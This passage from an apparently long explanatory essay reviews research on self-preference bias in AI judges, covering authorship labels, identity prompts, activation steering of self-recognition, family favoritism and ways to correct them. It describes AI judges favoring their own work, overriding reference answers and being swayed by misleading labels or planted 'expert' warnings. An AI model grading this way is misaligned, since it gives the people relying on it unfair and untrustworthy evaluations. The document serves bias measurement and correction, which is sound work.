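Swapping the labels moved the AI judges by 34.3 percentage points and the people by 13.7, both toward the text labeled as human. In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points. The effect also appeared with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it did not depend on Queneau's fame. A judge's response to a label can thus reflect its general attitude toward a type of author. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem because both their labels described a language model.

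Haverals and Martin also found that judges changed their reasons along with their verdicts. One passage had to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. AI judges chose that version 28.9% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written. One judge praised it for leaving the letter out. In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of explanations. Arguments about whether a text followed its rule switched to favoring the other text 30.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity.

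This matters for the one-mechanism hypothesis because it suggests that a belief about authorship can change how a judge assesses content, as well as adding or subtracting points. If a label can make a broken rule look satisfied, it might also make an argument for the traffic charge look stronger. However, the judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying a verdict the label had already produced. The passages also took no position for a judge to accept or reject.

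### Changing who the model thinks it is

A researcher can also keep the material the same and change the judge's identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the pleasant words and "Gemini" with the unpleasant ones 98.4% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, where the model had no hidden instruction stating its identity, the figure was 52.7%, which is close to chance.

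Adding one sentence that told the model which model it was could restore or reverse the preference. GPT-4o's preference for its own name over Gemini's was 94.3% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT and 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, with its preference for its own name over GPT's falling from 98.9% to 55.6% when the researchers told it that it was GPT. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model that does not exist, so it did not depend on a reputation the models had learned about. Telling a model that it was *not* ChatGPT did not produce a preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to cause the effect.

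These experiments changed the models' identity very effectively, but the models were sorting words rather than grading answers. Lehr and colleagues' word tests also didn't establish whether a model's opinions change with its assigned name. Its opinions might change, since DeepSeek agreed less with a statement about Taiwan when Germani and Spitale named DeepSeek as the statement's author. A proper test would ask the model for its position under each identity and then have it grade memos arguing for each side.

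The closest approach to that test is *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), which reports that a model kept its first answer more often when it could see that answer while making its final choice. When the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from another model of similar size, seeing it no longer made a significant difference. The model chose a different answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see the first one and 31.3% when it couldn't.

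This result fits two separate influences better than a single mechanism, at least for short answers that a model is choosing rather than grading. Changing the author did remove an attachment to a position, which on its own would suggest a single mechanism. But when the original answer was hidden, the model still returned to it in about two thirds of cases. It evidently had some reason besides ownership, probably that it believed the answer was correct, and the label removed only the added effect of ownership.

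*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of debates between AI agents. Each agent has a belief, a probability distribution over the possible answers, and updates it after seeing its own and the other agents' answers. Identity bias changes how much weight an agent gives to its own answer or to the others'. Removing the agents' names is meant to equalize the weights, but each agent still starts with its own belief. Because the model assumes that belief and identity are separate, it can't be evidence that they are.

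### Steering recognition inside a model

Labels leave open what happens when a judge infers authorship for itself. To study that, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. If activations differ consistently between two situations, the average difference gives a direction, written v. Researchers can add the direction to an activation h, or remove it:

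h′ = h + cv (steering), or h′ = h − (h·v)v (removal)

The vector v has length 1, and c sets the strength. If a direction represents "I wrote this", adding it should make the model claim to have written a text, and removing it should make the model do so less often.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a direction that behaves this way. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery who led the summarization study.) They compared the model's activations on its own text and on human text, using 290 pairs that the model had attributed correctly. Adding the direction at the middle layers could make the model identify every text as its own, whoever wrote it, and subtracting it could make the model identify none as its own. Removing the direction cut the rate at which the model identified text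 as its own from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally uses it to some extent.

They also applied the direction only to the tokens of the text under review, which they call coloring. The model switched its verdict about which of two texts it had written, even though they changed nothing directly at the point where it gives its answer. Coloring could therefore let researchers change the apparent author of a memo without changing its wording or adding a label.

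Before using the direction that way, researchers would need to know what else it represents. Ackerman and Panickssery checked that it did not simply make the model say yes, by steering the model on an unrelated question about recognizing names. They call this general tendency to say yes "agreement", which is different from agreeing with a position. The texts that matched the direction best were cheerful and conversational, and the worst matches were unpleasant or highly technical, so the direction may partly mark text that sounds like an AI assistant. With all texts cut to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing but had little or no success telling it from other models' writing. If assistants also tend to express certain opinions, the model might not recognize a memo with an unwelcome conclusion as its own because of the memo's position. The two preferences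 would then share part of a mechanism, but the researchers did not test positions or grades.

These results count against familiarity as a possible common cause. The model's own text was usually more predictable to it than human text, but its claims of authorship correlated only weakly and inconsistently with perplexity (at most 0.16). At least in this small model, recognition did not depend on familiarity alone.

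Steering can also change a model's answers without changing how it processes the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 70B along a direction related to its uncertainty about upcoming words strongly changed whether it identified a summary as its own. Most of the effect came from steering activations outside the summary, which suggests that the steering affected how the model processed the question or produced the answer, rather than how it processed the summary. The test used only 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people, but it is still a reason to steer only the activations on the text when the aim is to change apparent authorship.

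### Steering the preference itself

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered self-preference rather than self-recognition. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of three other models determined whether it was justified in choosing its own. The team overlaps with Roytburg and colleagues, who later developed the proxy control.

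The researchers built steering directions in two ways. One took the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts. The other used optimization to search for a direction that made the biased verdicts less likely. They built each kind both with authorship labels in the prompt and without them, and compared the results with fine-tuning on the panel's choices. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed, so a good method would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two:

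| Method | Unjustified choices of own summary | Correct choices of own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Average difference, unlabeled | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized, labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimized, unlabeled | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The often-quoted 97% is the share of *unjustified* self-preference that steering reversed. Steering also reversed most legitimate self-preference in three of the four versions, and nearly half in the other. A judge that always chose the other model's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the average-difference directions come close to those scores. Fine-tuning corrected half as many unjustified choices but did far less damage.

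One set of results may contain a reporting error. A prompt that warned the judge about its bias reportedly reversed none of the judge's unjustified choices, all of its correct choices of its own summary, and 88% of its correct choices of the other summary. These results would make sense if the last two figures were the shares left *unchanged*. The same could be true of the results for the optimized direction with labels. However, when discussing the average-difference directions, the researchers treat the high figures for legitimate self-preference as reversals.

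The panel's "unjustified" labels were also unreliable. Human reviewers agreed with 84.7% of the panel's decisions that supported the judge's choice of its own summary, but with only 43.8% of those that called such a choice unjustified. Many of the reversals counted as corrections may therefore have replaced a reasonable choice with a worse one.

Average-difference steering reversed only 20% to 23% of the judge's choices of the other summary. It would have reversed most of them if it worked by reversing whatever the judge preferred. Instead, it pushed the judge away from its own text, or toward GPT-3.5's, regardless of which text the judge considered better. A model may therefore represent something about a text's source separately from its judgment of the text's quality. These results don't show that models separate authorship from stance, because news summaries rarely take a position.

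Researchers could test the connection directly by coloring all four traffic memos as another author's work and measuring how much the judge still preferred the memos that support the charge. If the preference shrank and the coloring had not changed the judge's opinion of the charge, at least part of the preference would depend on the same internal signal as recognition. They could also run the reverse test by changing the judge's opinion, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their fictional scholar. If their model also began to claim that it had written other people's praise of him, its judgments of authorship would depend partly on its opinions. No published study appears to have run either test.

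## Which correction works for which cause

In the invented memo scores, the judge gave 7.4 to its own memo for the traffic charge and 5.9 to another model's memo against it. Suppose the city hides authorship so well that the judge treats its own memo like anyone else's. The memo's score drops to 7.0, and its lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1. Hiding authorship has removed all 0.4 points that authorship added. The city would consider this a failure only if it had assumed that authorship caused the whole gap.

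Replacing the judge can also fail to remove the gap. A judge from a third company that also supports the charge, and responds to agreement just as strongly, gives the memos 7.0 and 5.9, so the gap is again 1.1. A judge that opposes the charge gives them 5.9 and 7.0, so the other memo wins. But if authorship had contributed 1.2 points and agreement 0.3, a judge from another company with the same view would have cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.3.

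A developer can also apply a correction to the wrong judge. Roytburg and colleagues re-tested 11 judges on programming problems. Qwen 2.5 3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 50.1%, the highest of the group, but it gave other models' wrong answers slightly more, so it had no self-preference to correct. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers only 25.8%, one of the lower figures, but that was 10.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, the largest excess of the 11. The researchers warn that corrections that ignore this difference "risk catching the wrong culprit".

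| Correction | Cause it could reach | Evidence | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names | Bias from author labels | Judges favor their own answers without names too | Little |
| Changing a few words | Recognition, familiar wording | Small gains when the judge's answer is wrong | Right verdicts of some strong judges; precise terms |
| Rewriting into one style | Recognition, familiar wording, formatting | Conflicting results | Detail in the arguments |
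| Barring self-grading | Recognition, the judge's own wording and mistakes | Judges still favor their model family | Accuracy, if the barred model was the best judge |
| Panels from several families | Wording and views peculiar to one family | Little help when judges make the same mistakes | Accuracy, if weak judges outvote a good one |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Guessing, surface features | Mixed | Use of a reference the judge disbelieves |
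| Steering | Recognition, or self-preference as a whole | Reverses many wrong choices | Many right choices |
| Reference answers | Stance, where an answer key exists | Some judges override the reference | Fairness, if the reference takes a side |
| Scoring the argument apart from its conclusion | Stance | Almost none on policy questions | Attention to whether the conclusion is true |

### Hiding names, changing words and rewriting

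Hiding names can only remove the effect of being told who wrote a text. That effect was small in Ansari and colleagues' medical study, where judges favored their own answers about as much with names as without them. Hiding names is still worthwhile because labels introduce other biases. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" between two pieces of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 22.

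Replacing two words with synonyms has slightly reduced harmful self-preference, but we can't tell from a reduction whether the cause was recognition or familiar wording. Mahbub and Feng also tried replacing four words, adding spelling errors and using Tarot, a program that disguises authorship. To evaluate such methods, they suggest comparing how much each one changes a judge's verdicts on its own answers with how much it changes the judge's verdicts on other models' answers. If both change equally, the method has probably just made the text worse.

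Substituting synonyms is riskier in a policy memo than in a reading comprehension answer. Replacing "charge" with "tax" may change how readers see the proposal, and replacing "may" with "will" changes the forecast. A program that substitutes synonyms in memos would need a list of words it must not replace.

Full rewriting has produced opposite results. Having a third model rewrite both answers is safer than having the judge paraphrase only its competitor's answer. Neither method should do much to reduce the effect of stance agreement, since a faithful rewrite keeps the answer's position.

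Standardizing only the formatting avoids most of the risk. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. One test used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. The share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for plain prose was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

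On 30 of these pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A judge that writes with headings and lists will therefore seem to favor its own answers over those of a model that writes plain paragraphs. Converting both answers to the same format removes that advantage without changing their wording.

Soumik's comparison provides less evidence about self-preference. In 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. The study did not measure whether the judges agreed with the answers.

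### Changing who does the judging

Mahbub and Feng recommend barring a model from grading its own output, which removes any effect of recognizing its own text and its leniency toward its own mistakes. But the replacement grader may be closely related to the model it grades, and Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favor related models.

They used four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order. The average of these scores is the support that judge family j gives candidate family c:

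P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how good family c's answers are in general, and γ_jc is any extra support that judge j gives them. Comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the average support it gives the others mixes favoritism with quality. Across the four families, the b terms sum to zero and so do each judge's γ terms, so the difference for family f is (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff). Comparing the support that different judges give the same family's answers removes b_f and leaves only (4/3)γ_ff.

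| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same-family preference | Figure from the obvious comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have equal same-family preference, but the obvious comparison makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. A developer relying on that comparison would have replaced the Qwen judge and kept Yi.

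The average same-family preference was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. For comparison, the median gap between neighboring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 points. Quality doesn't seem to explain the preference. Two human annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect about the same (0.370 before and 0.382 after, in log-odds). The study lists only two models per family and used both sizes as judges in different runs, so it is unclear how it excluded self-grading from every run.

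A rule against self-grading should cover a model's whole family, whether the preference comes from familiar wording or shared views. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different result from the balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference may be instability, since 55.4% of all verdicts changed when the answers were reordered.

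Mahbub and Feng also recommend a majority vote among several decisive judges, though none of their experiments tested one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding judges did not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges tended to make the same errors. If the errors of n judges correlate at r, averaging their scores reduces noise only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. At r = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

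Adding judges does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose three outside judges grade the two memos, and two of them support the charge while the third opposes it. The two supporters each score the memo for the charge 1.1 points higher than the other memo, and the opponent scores it 1.1 points lower. A majority vote picks the memo for the charge, and averaging the scores leaves it ahead by about 0.37 points. With two supporters and two opponents, the average gap is zero.

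To reduce stance agreement, the city should ask each candidate judge for its position, choose a panel that balances the two sides, and average the scores. Choosing judges by company might balance the panel, but only by chance. Balance makes sense only where both positions are reasonable. On a question of fact, adding a judge that gives a false answer makes the panel worse.

### Measuring self-preference on answers of equal quality

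A city could instead look for a judge that doesn't favor its own work. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on answers of matched quality to 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. To match the answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Each of the 20 models then judged the matched pairs in both orders.

The bias measure is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs written by two other models. It is how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias: it chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, so β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229.

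A judge that always picks the first answer would get a β of zero, so the researchers also checked how often each model picked the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers, four favored others' answers and three had a β within 0.08 of zero.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they argue that it does. The baseline counts each pair twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so any such preference cancels out of it. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat writes and favors long answers, its β will be high even if it would favor anyone's long answers equally. Checking how other judges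 ruled on the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did, would remove any general preference that the judges share.

The matching on quality is also loose. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point gap that counted as equal. Still, the results for LongCat and Claude barely changed when the researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 0.75. The automatic groupings matched those of three human experts in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

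The requests gave the judges little to disagree about. In one matched pair on cleaning a showerhead, both answers recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it. This might explain why a version of DeepSeek-V3 had a β of only 0.024, even though DeepSeek-V3 had the most severe harmful self-preference of Mahbub and Feng's original five judges, on questions where the two answers always chose different options. The versions and tasks differed, so this is only a guess, but a judge that responds mainly to agreement would behave this way. A low β on requests like these is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge on tasks where answers may take different positions, such as policy memos.

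### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues also tested a correction in which the judge compares the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing a winner, so that one appealing feature can't determine the choice. They report that it reduced β by an average of 31.5% across four judges with high bias. LongCat's β fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges' fell by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

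It is unclear exactly what they tested. They say that a majority vote over the five comparisons determines the winner, but the prompt they print allows the judge to output only a single letter, and a program can't count five votes from one letter. If they used that prompt, the correction amounts to telling the judge to consider five qualities. They say that the judges could still recognize clearly better answers but give no figures.

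Having judges score criteria such as accuracy and logic separately could reduce the influence of style and formatting. It is less likely to reduce stance agreement, because a judge will tend to find the memo it agrees with more accurate and more logical. In Soumik's comparison, scoring five similar criteria changed judges' agreement with human verdicts by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points.

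Having a judge reason before its verdict has mixed effects on self-preference, even after controlling for question difficulty. It seems better at stopping judges from relying on surface features. Soumik found that it reduced the preference for formatted text from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. However, reasoning also lets a judge argue from its own beliefs, as Lee and colleagues saw when GPT-4o cited its own knowledge against the reference.

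Steering requires access to the model's internals. The versions tried so far have been tested on news summaries, where they reversed many correct choices as well as incorrect ones.

A reference answer can counteract a judge's false belief if the judge follows it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 usually followed it, but GPT-4o often did not. For a policy memo, a reference answer would itself take a side. A sheet of agreed facts, such as traffic counts and the cost of collecting the charge, would be safer because it would make no recommendation and both memos would have to be consistent with it.

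### Whether agreement should be removed

Mahbub and Feng argue that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely. That would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, and a judge without such beliefs couldn't grade. They propose the more modest goal of keeping the judge from relying too much on what it already believes.

The argument is strongest for questions with a right answer. A judge that can identify the correct option should pick it, and its own answer will often be correct. The argument is weaker for a question like the traffic charge, where people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do. In that case, the city can ask the judge to give less weight to its prior view and more to the evidence in the memos.

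A simple model shows what that would mean. Let the judge's odds that the charge will reduce congestion be

odds after reading = (odds before reading)^w × (strength of the evidence)

With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief. With w = 0, the judge's prior view has no effect. Suppose the judge starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the charge will work, and the evidence in the memos points the other way by 3 to 1. The final odds are 4/3 with w = 1, so the judge still rates the charge as more likely to work than not, but 2/3 with w = 0.5, so it rates the charge as more likely to fail.

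Keeping w at 1 gives the most accurate forecast from the judge, but someone who wants to know how much a memo adds to the debate has reason to lower it. City officials already have their own views, and a grade that includes the judge's prior view partly reflects what the judge thought before reading anything.

Mahbub and Feng's point still applies to the last term. Deciding how strongly a traffic study supports a forecast requires beliefs about research methods and cities, so even a judge with w = 0 would rely on its beliefs. It is also unclear whether anyone can set w reliably, since telling judges to put their own views aside has not fully worked.

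A more practical way to pursue the same goal is to score the argument separately from its conclusion. The city could remove each memo's recommendation and ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether each forecast has a source, whether the source supports it, and whether the memo accounts for the burden on people who have to drive. The city would then combine the answers using priorities it had set in advance, so the result would reflect the city's values rather than the judge's. Narrow questions also helped Jin and colleagues' checkers with medical images.

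Separate scoring also addresses what *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias, in which a judge checks only whether the conclusion is right and misses faulty reasoning. But the judge can usually infer a memo's side from its arguments, so some stance agreement is likely to remain. The method can also make a judge easier to mislead. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that adding a plausible explanation shifts verdicts on an unchanged answer. And a false and dangerous conclusion should count against an argument, however well written.

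### An audit before choosing a correction

The following procedure combines the controls from these studies. No published study appears to have carried it out in full on policy questions.

1. Ask the judge for its position before it sees any memos. Use a new conversation and several wordings, and offer a neutral option in some of them. If the answers conflict, record that the judge has no stable position on the question. Keep its answers out of the grading prompt, because a judge may defer to an opinion it finds there. In one test from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied, but failed the job anyway because the prompt contained a false warning from an "expert".

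2. Fill all four cells for many questions. The judge and another model each write a memo for both sides, with the same length and format. A judge with the opposite view should score the same memos, so that differences in quality cancel out. Measure how predictable each memo is to each judge, and run every comparison in both orders. If a judge picks the memo it prefers with probability p each time and errs at random, its verdict changes between the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been following position.

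3. Estimate the authorship and stance effects for each question, then average them and calculate an interval. If the estimates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 questions give a 95% interval of about ±0.2. That is enough to detect an authorship effect of 0.3, but not one of 0.1. Check also whether the authorship effect shrinks among memos that are equally predictable to the judge.

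4. Choose the correction that fits the larger effect. If it is authorship, bar the judge and its relatives from grading their own family's work, and standardize the formatting. If it is stance, use judges with opposing positions, a sheet of agreed facts and separate scores for the arguments. If both effects are small but verdicts often change with the order, the judge is unreliable, and a better judge will help more than either correction.

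5. Check that right verdicts survive. Use questions with known answers, and report separate results for cases where the judge's own answer was right and where it was wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 70 of 100 pairs. Before the correction, it picks the right answer in 95% of those pairs and 30% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 75.5%. Afterwards the rates are 88% and 45%. Harmful self-preference has fallen considerably, but overall accuracy is slightly lower, at 75.1%.

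The last check should include more than one kind of material. Soumik combined criteria, reasoning and both answer orders, counting a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. For Llama 3.3 70B, this raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 4.5 points but lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, partly because every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong.

Policy memos have no answer key, but an auditor can plant the same kind of mistake, such as a wrong total or a source that doesn't support the claim, in memos on both sides. A good correction makes the judge catch more of the errors in memos it agrees with, without missing more in memos it disagrees with. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating bias checks regularly, because a judge's behavior can change when its developer updates the model.
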